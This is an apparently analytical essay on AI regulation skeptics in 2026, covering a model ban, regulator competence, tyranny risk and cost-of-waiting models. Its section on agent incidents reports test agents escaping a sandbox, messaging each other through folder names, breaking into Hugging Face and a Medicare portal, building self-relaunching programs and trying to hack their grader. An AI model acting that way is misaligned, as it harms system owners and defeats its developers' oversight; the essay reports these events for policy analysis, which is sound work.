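The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company set the public release for 9 July. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that no permission was required or granted. But The Economist's *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* argued that permission was now compulsory in practice. It cited a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him not to release the model without approval.

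### Incompetence, abuse or lack of preparation

Writers at Reason thought these events confirmed their view of regulators. In a column headlined "The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!", Nick Gillespie predicted that consumers would suffer most. He recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told Congress in 2018 that he was ready to work on reform, and admitted that large companies can comply with new rules more easily than small ones.

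Elizabeth Nolan Brown objected mainly to abuse of power. In Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's new AI model* (2026), she wrote that the ban "sure looks like payback". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. She and Gillespie described different faults. Training can help officials tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, but it would only make vindictive officials more effective.

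The Fable ban also does badly by Broughel's standards. The government didn't publish evidence of a problem, and its remedy, which was aimed at foreigners, affected far more people because nobody could apply it as written. It also passed over a milder alternative. The eventual solution was a better filter, which Anthropic might have added while the model stayed online. In the officials' defence, they had to act on an urgent warning about a powerful model, and a delay would have been harmful if the warning had been right.

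The opposing explanation is that the government improvised because it had refused to prepare. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that in June 2025 the administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick promised that the institute's standards would stop holding innovators back. Within a year, the same body was reviewing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* focuses on the lack of a plan, and Ball also blamed officials who had dismissed the risks.

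This explanation fits the timing better, because the ban came before the government had an agreed test for whether a model was dangerous. A prepared government might still have done badly. The handling of GPT-5.6 is slight evidence that practice helps, since some companies could use the model throughout and the public waited only 13 days after the preview began. But nobody had reported an urgent jailbreak in GPT-5.6, so it was an easier case.

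Skeptics who demand a competent regulator can also prevent one from developing. If they persuade a government not to hire testers or write procedures, it will probably handle the first emergency badly, and they can then cite that failure as proof that governments can't regulate AI. Sacks reportedly helped to narrow the May order. By August he was dismissing the regulation sought by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for slow service. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

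### How to judge competence in advance

Nobody can show that an institution is good at a new task before it has tried, so a skeptic who demands such proof before allowing an attempt sets an impossible condition. But several kinds of indirect evidence could be available before a treaty gives anyone binding powers.

One is a trial with known answers. Suppose independent experts give a testing institute 40 jailbreaks, 20 of which would help a serious attacker, without saying which ones. If the institute identifies 18 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one of the other 20, it has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It could publish these rates even if the jailbreaks had to remain secret, which matters because the American tests are classified.

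Even an institute this good should be slow to withdraw a product. If only ten of every 1,000 reported jailbreaks are dangerous, it will catch nine of them and raise about 50 false alarms among the other 990, so only about 15 percent of its alarms will be real. A competent regulator would therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and reserve bans for cases that a second test confirms or that can't wait.

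The regulator would also need a shared definition of a serious jailbreak. After the Fable ban, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would take and how easily other people could find the technique. Anthropic hopes this work might become a template for global coordination. A scale that companies write for themselves may be too lenient, but governments could test it on past cases and change it.

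Existing treaty bodies also provide evidence. Broughel says the International Atomic Energy Agency has a mixed record, and names Iran and North Korea. In North Korea, the failure was in enforcement rather than inspection. The agency's inspectors found in 1992 that the country's samples didn't match what it had declared about its plutonium, but other governments failed to stop the weapons programme.

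Before the Gulf War of 1991, international nuclear inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme, which they learned about after the war. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agency might learn from its mistakes in the same way, if the first serious mistake left enough time to do so. It could also adopt similarly wide access from the beginning.

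### Caplan's estimates

Better inspectors wouldn't reassure someone who fears what a competent authority might do. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, addressed this fear in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork, but also said how his estimate would change with circumstances.

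| Circumstances | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Everything he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Parents can cheaply screen embryos for personality and choose freely | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it heavily | 10% |

The figures for screening reflect his worry that rulers could use the technology to breed obedient citizens. The number of countries makes a much larger difference. He estimates that lasting tyranny would be 250 times as likely under a single world government as it would be if today's countries all survived.

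Caplan bases his argument on the history of the Soviet Union and China. Both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over. Freer countries helped, because citizens and officials could see that people elsewhere lived better. A totalitarian world government would have no richer neighbour to be compared with and no foreign army to fear. It might begin as a democracy and change much later. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of some other disaster could be used to justify creating such a government.

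Caplan's chapter is about world government, though, and an AI treaty is an agreement between countries that remain independent. The nuclear inspectors in Vienna haven't reduced the number of independent states. By his own figures, then, a treaty should worry him only as far as it makes a single government more likely. Suppose a treaty raised the chance of eventual unification by 2 percentage points in a world whose countries would otherwise all survive. The risk of lasting tyranny would rise by about 0.5 percentage points (0.02 × 24.9). If tyranny and extinction were equally bad, the treaty would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by more than that. Caplan suggested that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case the treaty would have to lower the risk of extinction further.

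Countries could also lose their independence without a treaty. If one government won a race to superintelligence and used it to dominate the others, its country could be the only independent one left.

### Thiel's argument

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made a similar argument in religious terms in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He said that people who fear nuclear war, biological weapons or AI usually turn to world government as the solution. For AI, he imagined an authority that would control every computer and log every keystroke so that nobody could program a dangerous system. He wondered whether this would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

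Thiel thinks a modern Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising peace and safety. He also believes that most technology outside computing has stagnated for decades, so he might consider a body that slowed research harmful even if it never became a tyranny.

Douthat suggested that such a ruler might use the tools Thiel's companies were building, and Thiel replied that he didn't think that was what he was doing. Douthat's challenge was fair, because governments can acquire powerful surveillance technology without an AI treaty.

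The authority Thiel described is much more intrusive than the inspections Scher and colleagues propose, which wouldn't record what anyone types. Thiel could answer that powers tend to grow, especially in a crisis. But how plausible that is for a particular institution depends on who controls it and what prevents it from expanding.

Neither Caplan nor Thiel described an international AI body that he would accept. We can only infer from their arguments that Caplan would prefer a design that leaves countries independent, and that Thiel would prefer one that doesn't monitor individuals or gain new powers whenever people are frightened.

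### What evidence of danger can't settle

Evidence that AI is dangerous can outweigh a fear of tyranny, but it can't remove it. Suppose an agency would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe but has a 3 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, the agency removes 1 percentage point of risk and adds 3, so it does more harm than good. If new evidence raises the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent, the agency is worthwhile because it removes 10 points, though it still adds 3.

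Thiel would probably object that a frightened public would create a more powerful agency. If the agency's chance of becoming a tyranny rose to 12 percent, it would again do more harm than good. By his reckoning, more evidence of danger might then make matters worse. The answer could change if the agency were designed to keep the chance of tyranny low however frightened people become.

Such a design might give the inspectors a narrow task, such as counting chips in large data centres, and no police or army of their own. It could divide control between rivals, as Buterin's three signatures would. The agency could also expire unless governments renewed it, like the licensing laws Broughel has in mind. Skeptics could check most of these features in a draft, years before the agency existed, so they can judge conditions about power much earlier than conditions about harm.

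The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, mentioned two more safeguards in its criticism of the White House that July, both of which would apply if Congress created a system for vetting models. Officials would have to publish their reasons, and companies and scientists could challenge them. Congress would also define the limits of officials' power. Cato wasn't endorsing such a system, but it thought these safeguards would limit abuse and that the White House process had little or nothing like them.

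Anthropic drew a similar lesson from the ban. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026) pointed out that by November Amodei was proposing to give regulators more power over frontier models, only months after the administration had acted against his company. After the same arbitrary decision, Reason's writers wanted officials to have less power, while Amodei wanted clearer law.

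Written limits can fail, however, as they did in June. The order's assurance about licensing meant only that one section created no new power to require permission. The government kept its other powers, so ten days later the Commerce Department could use export controls to remove a model from the market. A treaty with a narrow mandate could be circumvented in the same way if its members could use sanctions or export bans to demand what the inspectors couldn't. Skeptics would have good reason to ask for limits on the members as well as on the agency.

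The right to leave is probably the best protection against a tyrannical agency, but it also weakens the treaty. Countries can withdraw from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, and North Korea used that right while developing a bomb. If a country could train a forbidden AI model within six months of withdrawing, three months' notice would leave the others little time to respond. A year's notice, with inspectors staying throughout, would give them more time and still let any country leave.

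## What the skeptics said after the AI agent incidents of 2026

Skeptics can judge a treaty's withdrawal clause from a draft, but those who asked for proof of harm had to wait for an incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. Most of the skeptics had stated their conditions for international rules by then, so what they said afterwards is a small test of whether such conditions predict a change of mind.

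### The incidents

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July OpenAI was testing agents that ran on unreleased models. Each agent had to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a secret code. According to The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for one another in the folder names of an internal service. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate posted more than 70,000 messages and files there and assigned work to one another. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator access to several clusters of servers, and built programs that relaunched themselves when deleted.

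MacCarthy and Beier (2026) explain in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the agents tried to get a better score by looking online for answers to the test and then for clues to how OpenAI was grading them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they also tried to hack the grader. In the same month, Højmark and colleagues published their laboratory evidence that training can teach a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards.

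In June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". From late May through June, other OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki for programmers, sharing answers and ways around the company's network restrictions.

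By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The Batch reports that agents being tested at Anthropic, Google and Meta also went beyond what their developers intended, and MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Yet nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal.

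### Which demands the incidents met

In 2023 Thierer asked for a focus on "actual real-world harms". The agents harmed real computers belonging to a company and a government, and nobody had told the agents to attack either one. In the July case, however, OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software as part of a hacking exercise. They left the exercise and chose a new target without being told to.

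The warning sign that most closely matches what OpenAI's agents did came from a viewer of Verdon's debate with Leahy, who described a Minecraft agent that hacks its own computer. OpenAI's agents also had a narrow task and broke out of the computers that confined them. They then went further than the viewer's example by attacking another company.

Thierer's own test is much stricter and requires harm that is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. Unauthorised access to a server injures nobody, and nobody died. The programs that relaunched themselves were a small example of what losing control might look like, but nothing suggests that Hugging Face lost its servers permanently.

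Buterin's condition for a pause is warning signs from AI close to superintelligence, even if it has done no actual damage. Whether the events of July meet that condition depends on how close to superintelligence the models were and how much harm more capable models could do by behaving the same way. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, the nonprofit that investigated the intrusion. MacCarthy and Beier quote her as writing that the intrusion felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

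Cotra's figure is an impression that nobody can check, but Amodei's forecast is closer to the testable hypothesis that Andreessen asked for because it specifies a capability, a scale of damage and a date. The forecast will be wrong if the best models of September 2027 still can't hijack computers on anything like that scale in tests.

Broughel's first step requires officials to show that a problem is severe or systemic. The incidents involved similar failures at four companies, which is much better evidence of a systemic problem than anyone had when he wrote in 2023. He assumed that early signs of trouble would come before any disaster, and so far he has been right.

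Verdon prefers no regulation until people understand the technology. The intrusion suggests that even the developers don't understand it well, so by his rule it is a reason to keep waiting.

### Amodei's plan

The heads of the leading American AI companies had begun to support stronger rules before September. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. At about the same time, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of AI.

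Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of those days couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, and the Hugging Face incident showed him what misaligned agents can do together. He wants companies to slow down but not stop, and proposes three steps:

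1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

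Reason reports that Amodei's third step is for the United States and China to agree to test their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment before release. A "global standards body" could oversee this. He admits that giving it "real teeth will be a challenge", because either country might keep secret models that it never tests. This proposal is stricter than shared testing standards, since governments would have to make companies use the tests, but much less strict than limits on training.

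However, a test before release would not have prevented the incident that persuaded him. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the summer's failures happened during research and testing, before anyone outside the companies could use the models. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed that the agents could reach the internet, but a standards body that saw only finished models would have been involved too late.

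Amodei also wants to stop China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. He would crack down on smuggling and restrict China's remote use of data centres abroad. These restrictions would make cooperation harder, since China has less reason to admit inspectors from a country that is trying to cut off its chips. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up about six months after an American pause. If American companies instead worked at half speed while Chinese companies worked at full speed, a six-month lead would disappear in a year, and American models would have been delayed by only six months. However gradually the Americans slow down, the delay can't exceed their lead unless China slows down too, so Amodei may need either China's cooperation or the restrictions.

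His follow-up essay at the end of November says less about other countries. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its proposals for legislation. Companies would have to assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, which would cover experiments like the one in July. A government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei now prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities over limits on compute. He also intends his principles to guide laws outside the United States, though these would be separate national laws rather than an agreement between states.

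Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, objects to this change of emphasis. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that Amodei mentions international coordination "sparingly" and seems to think a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks safety would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The need for a treaty therefore depends partly on how long the safety research will take, which nobody knows.

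Governments did less than either man proposed. The Center for American Progress urged the two countries to use their September dialogue to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development, though it didn't expect a treaty. In October, the treasury secretary said the United States would propose an incident warning system to China, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). At home, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but its commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

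### What the skeptics said next

Two days after Amodei's first essay, Reason published Tosin Akintola's reply, "AI Executives Want International Regulation. They Could Just Slow Down Themselves." Akintola called the hope of coordinating with authoritarian governments naive and doubted that anyone could find neutral evaluators. Amodei's first step was modeled on banking, where the evaluators who work inside banks are federal employees, and Akintola found it hard to imagine an independent agency in the current political climate.

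This objection fits the November version of the plan better than the September one, whose example of an evaluator was METR, a private nonprofit. The November version would let government agencies, or private bodies they license, test models, and would let the government stop a company from training one. Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions, as he did after the Commerce Department's ban on Fable.

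Thierer told Reason that however good the intentions, "there is a realpolitik of global technological control". He meant that rival powers would act in their own interests, his main argument against treaties in 2023. The comment isn't about whether AI agents are dangerous, so he could have made it whatever had happened at Hugging Face.

Thierer's views on domestic rules also seem unchanged. In June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the government's growing intervention in AI, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). In September, he and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill to ban superintelligence. But a ban is the strictest rule available, and someone who rejects it could still accept a requirement to secure dangerous experiments. In 2023, Thierer said he could accept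 some registration.

In *Colliding AI governance narratives*, published on 1 August 2026, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, dismissed even the employees' letter as a revival of "2023-vintage fears". But the letter asked only for help in developing tools. Skeptics who say nobody could verify an AI agreement have a reason to support that work, since it would show whether they are right.

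Cowen stood by his earlier demands. He renewed his demand for trades in August, weeks after the intrusion. It was still open on 10 September, when Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, predicted that his own answer wouldn't satisfy Cowen. Cowen's position is consistent with what he had asked for, since the incidents produced neither a formal model of extinction nor a market fall that a worried investor could have predicted.

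There is less to compare for the others. Andreessen named regulation as a barrier to progress in June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, and Verdon and Buterin held their debate in March. The Cato Institute's criticism in July concerned the White House's handling of new models, not the behaviour of agents. None of this shows how they reacted to the incidents, so it shouldn't be read as a refusal to change their views.

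| Who | Earlier condition | Relevant event | Later statement | Domestic movement | International movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | Tangible, irreversible, catastrophic harm, and rivals who comply | Real but minor intrusions | "Realpolitik" reply, and attack on a superintelligence ban | None visible | None visible |
| Reason's writers | Regulators who are competent and don't abuse their power (inferred) | Amodei's plan for evaluators and a standards body | Companies can slow down themselves | None visible | None visible |
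| Cowen | A formal model, and trades that match beliefs | Intrusions, but no matching model or market fall | Renewed demand for trades | None visible | None visible |
| Andreessen | A testable hypothesis of danger | Amodei's dated forecast | June remarks came before the July intrusion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Verdon | Better understanding of the technology | Agents acted in ways OpenAI didn't intend | March debate came before the incidents | Unknown | Unknown |
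| Buterin | Signs that near-superintelligent AI risks catastrophe | Agents organised themselves and broke out | March debate came before the incidents | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cato Institute | Published reasons, and limits set by Congress | Voluntary White House Accord | July criticism was about vetting models | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the three who spoke had promised to change position after an event this small. But their replies suggest which conditions matter most to them. Reason and Thierer answered with arguments about the regulator and China. Their earlier doubts about these would have predicted that response better than Thierer's harm test. The people the incident moved, such as Amodei, already believed AI could be catastrophic.

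One writer, Rao (2026), used accelerationist language to argue for going slower. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* sums up the idea in a subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Suppose, for illustration, that full-speed development carries a 30 percent chance of an accident that leads governments to shut down AI research for five years. The expected loss is 1.5 years, so an accelerationist should accept a slower pace that prevents the accident and delays progress by only one year. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips, gave the opposite advice. He said, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

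### Small damage

A skeptic can say that the agents did little harm, and Amodei concedes this. But if most incidents are trivial and a few are terrible, small losses so far are weak evidence about the worst possible loss. If one incident in 1,000 were devastating, a list of 19 cases, the number OpenAI had published by mid-October, would have a 98 percent chance of containing no devastating incidents (0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.98).

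The tens of thousands of incidents under investigation are better evidence for the skeptics. If there were 20,000 and none was devastating, the true rate of disasters would probably be below one in 6,000. A rate of one in 1,000 would be practically impossible, because it should have produced about 20. This is reassuring about the models that companies were testing in 2026, but much less so about later ones, which Amodei worries will have the same faults and greater abilities.

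### Company negligence

MacCarthy and Beier write that OpenAI's controls were inadequate for agents that might try to escape, and that nobody was monitoring the agents while they kept trying. Better controls might have contained them. On this view, the summer's events resulted from ordinary carelessness, and the remedy is to make companies more careful.

That is probably right about July, but it doesn't support leaving companies alone. MacCarthy and Beier conclude from the same facts that governments should regulate how companies develop AI, which is what Andreessen most opposes. They add that every sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) has weaknesses, and that a capable enough model might escape even the best one available. Amodei warns against treating the incident as one company's failure, since Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents.

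Blaming the incidents on negligence is a better argument against a treaty than against domestic law. If American companies can prevent such accidents with known methods, an American law could require those methods without China's agreement. An accident in a Chinese laboratory could still reach American computers, but China has its own reasons to prevent one.

Reason's advice that executives should slow down voluntarily also treats the problem as one of company conduct. People who favour regulation have given the same advice. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) tells Amodei to "just do it", though he also wants Congress to act. The companies have shown some restraint. Anthropic let in evaluators, and Parekh reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. If such restraint lasts through 2027 while competition increases, Reason will have a good case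 that American companies don't need to be forced, though this would be little evidence about Chinese companies.

Reason also notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his essay. That makes him a possible bootlegger in Andreessen's sense, because a general slowdown could protect a company already near the front. But Altman and Elon Musk, who compete with him, endorsed the essay, and his plan would restrict Anthropic too.

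### Existing law

Andreessen thinks existing law already covers the known bad uses of AI. Breaking into computers is illegal, but usually only if a person meant to get in without permission. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, and no customer was misusing the model. Andreessen would regulate only the use of AI, so his approach has no obvious rule for an attack that happens during development.

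Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, and Hanson's plan would increase the payment. The July intrusion looks like the kind of near miss he had in mind. At least three of his conditions seem to apply, because the AI acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and had negligent owners. If the intrusion did $1 million of damage, and *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2 as in the earlier example, OpenAI would owe ($1 million + $1 million) × 2³ = $16 million, a small sum for a company of its size. With *F* at 10, it would owe $2 billion, which would give any developer a strong reason to check its sandbox. Existing law has no such multiplier, so it gives companies little reason to fear an accident that does little damage but could have done far more.

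### Rivals who won't comply

Thierer's realpolitik is the skeptics' most serious reason for not changing their position, because the incidents did nothing to answer it and Amodei shares much of the doubt. Both agree that either country could hide a model. Amodei concludes that governments should try to agree on rules anyway, while taking verification seriously, and *Reason* concludes that trying is naive. Evidence about agents can't settle this, but evidence about inspection might, such as a trial in which one country hides a training run and another country's inspectors try to find it.

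The objection is also much weaker against some rules than others. The Australian government did not learn for about three months that an American company's agent had broken into its portal. An agreement to warn a foreign government within a few days of discovering such a breach would not slow anyone's research, and a country that kept the rule would lose nothing to one that broke it. Victims could partly check compliance, because they sometimes find traces of an intrusion themselves and could compare them with the warnings they received. Thierer already favours regular communication between governments, so he could probably support this rule without changing his position.

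## Could the demanded evidence arrive before serious damage?

Governments could agree within months to warn each other about breaches. A limit on training would take much longer, because they would have to negotiate it, ratify it and train people to inspect data centres. A condition for accepting such a limit is useful only if

time to evidence + time to agreement + time to enforcement < time to damage.

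If a skeptic's evidence would arrive in three years and the damage in five, governments would have two years to do everything else.

### The cost of waiting

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how reliable the warning has to be. A rule costs *C* and prevents damage *D* if the danger is real, which has probability *p*. If the danger is real, a government that waits has probability *q* of getting a warning in time to adopt the rule. If the danger isn't real, no warning comes and the government never adopts the rule.

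Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs, on average,

*p*(1 − *q*)*D* + *pqC*.

The *D* term is the expected damage when no warning comes in time, and the *C* term is the expected cost of adopting the rule after a warning.

Let *C* be 1, *D* 50 and *p* 5 percent. Waiting then costs 0.05 × (1 − *q*) × 50 + 0.05 × *q* × 1, which simplifies to 2.5 − 2.45*q*. This is less than 1 only if *q* is more than 1.5 ÷ 2.45, or about 0.61. In general, waiting is cheaper when

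*q* > (*pD* − *C*) / (*p*(*D* − *C*)).

| Chance that the danger is real | Chance of a timely warning that makes waiting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1% | Any, even zero |
| 3% | More than 34% |
| 5% | More than 61% |
| 10% | More than 82% |
| 20% | More than 92% |

If the chance of serious damage is below 2 percent, waiting costs less even if no warning ever comes, because the rule costs more than the damage it would prevent on average. The cutoff is lower when the potential damage is larger. At Ball's estimate of 0.01 percent, acting now can be worthwhile only if the damage would be more than 10,000 times the cost of the rule, as it might be for human extinction.

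The model leaves out false alarms, rules that fail, and harm done by the rules themselves. False alarms count against waiting, because a government that relies on warnings may adopt a rule it doesn't need. If a harmless technology has a 20 percent chance of setting off an alarm, *q* has to be above 69 percent instead of 61.

The possibilities that a rule will fail or do harm both favour waiting, and they make a bigger difference. If the rule works only half the time, perhaps because rivals cheat, waiting is cheaper once *q* is above just 21 percent. If the rule always works but costs twice as much when governments adopt it early, because officials know less and make more mistakes, the threshold is 20 percent. If the rule works only half the time and also costs twice as much early, waiting is always cheaper. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about waiting if one has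 less faith in rules.

They may also have no idea what *p* is. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson thinks governments can still act, and recommends a "maximin" strategy of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 50 and the worst outcome of acting is a loss of 1, so maximin favours acting. But it would do so even if the probability of the danger were one in a billion, which is the kind of reasoning Broughel calls Pascal's mugging. Tokson avoids this by applying maximin only to risks that aren't trivial, but then someone has to estimate the probability after all. Maximin also gives no clear answer if the worst outcome of a rule is a permanent tyranny.

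### How long treaties take

Arms control has usually been slow. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives several dates in its notes. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty, which limited nuclear warheads, missiles and bombers, on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991. It took effect in 1994, about 12 years after the talks began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, could use an existing inspection agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had opened in 1957. An AI treaty would have to create such an agency.

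Enforcement also takes time. Under the draft, countries would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find their AI chips and move all but small collections to monitored sites. That is probably optimistic for countries with many private data centres.

Governments can act much faster when they ask very little of each other and have just had a scare. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government at first told its neighbours nothing. By late October, a convention was in force that required countries to report nuclear accidents likely to affect others. But it did not limit anyone's reactors, and it came after the accident.

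### Eight months of hacking tests

AI changed a great deal in 2026, in less time than any of the arms treaties took. The British government's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an April test on a range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps.

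The test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. The model started with access to the network, no defenders responded to the intrusion, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. About a month later, in May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

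The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to hold for much longer.

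The institute ran this test with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, so the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that any customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

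The April and December networks were too different for the results to give a rate of progress, but the institute has estimated one separately. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and in April two models exceeded even that pace, though this may have been a one-time jump. If capabilities did double every 4.7 months, they would grow about 200-fold in three years, the time START took to take effect after it was signed.

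### How much warning the tests gave

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI launched it. It published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Nobody could have negotiated a treaty, or even written a domestic law, in that time.

The more useful interval is the time before the same ability reaches people who face no safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions, so attackers gain a lot when open models catch up. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. The institute has since found a narrower gap, which The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts at about four months. The institute sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best models to prepare, but it doesn't know whether open models will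 match April's large advances as quickly.

Reports of real attacks give another rough measure. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were fixing weaknesses at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), this was still the official view on 3 November. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

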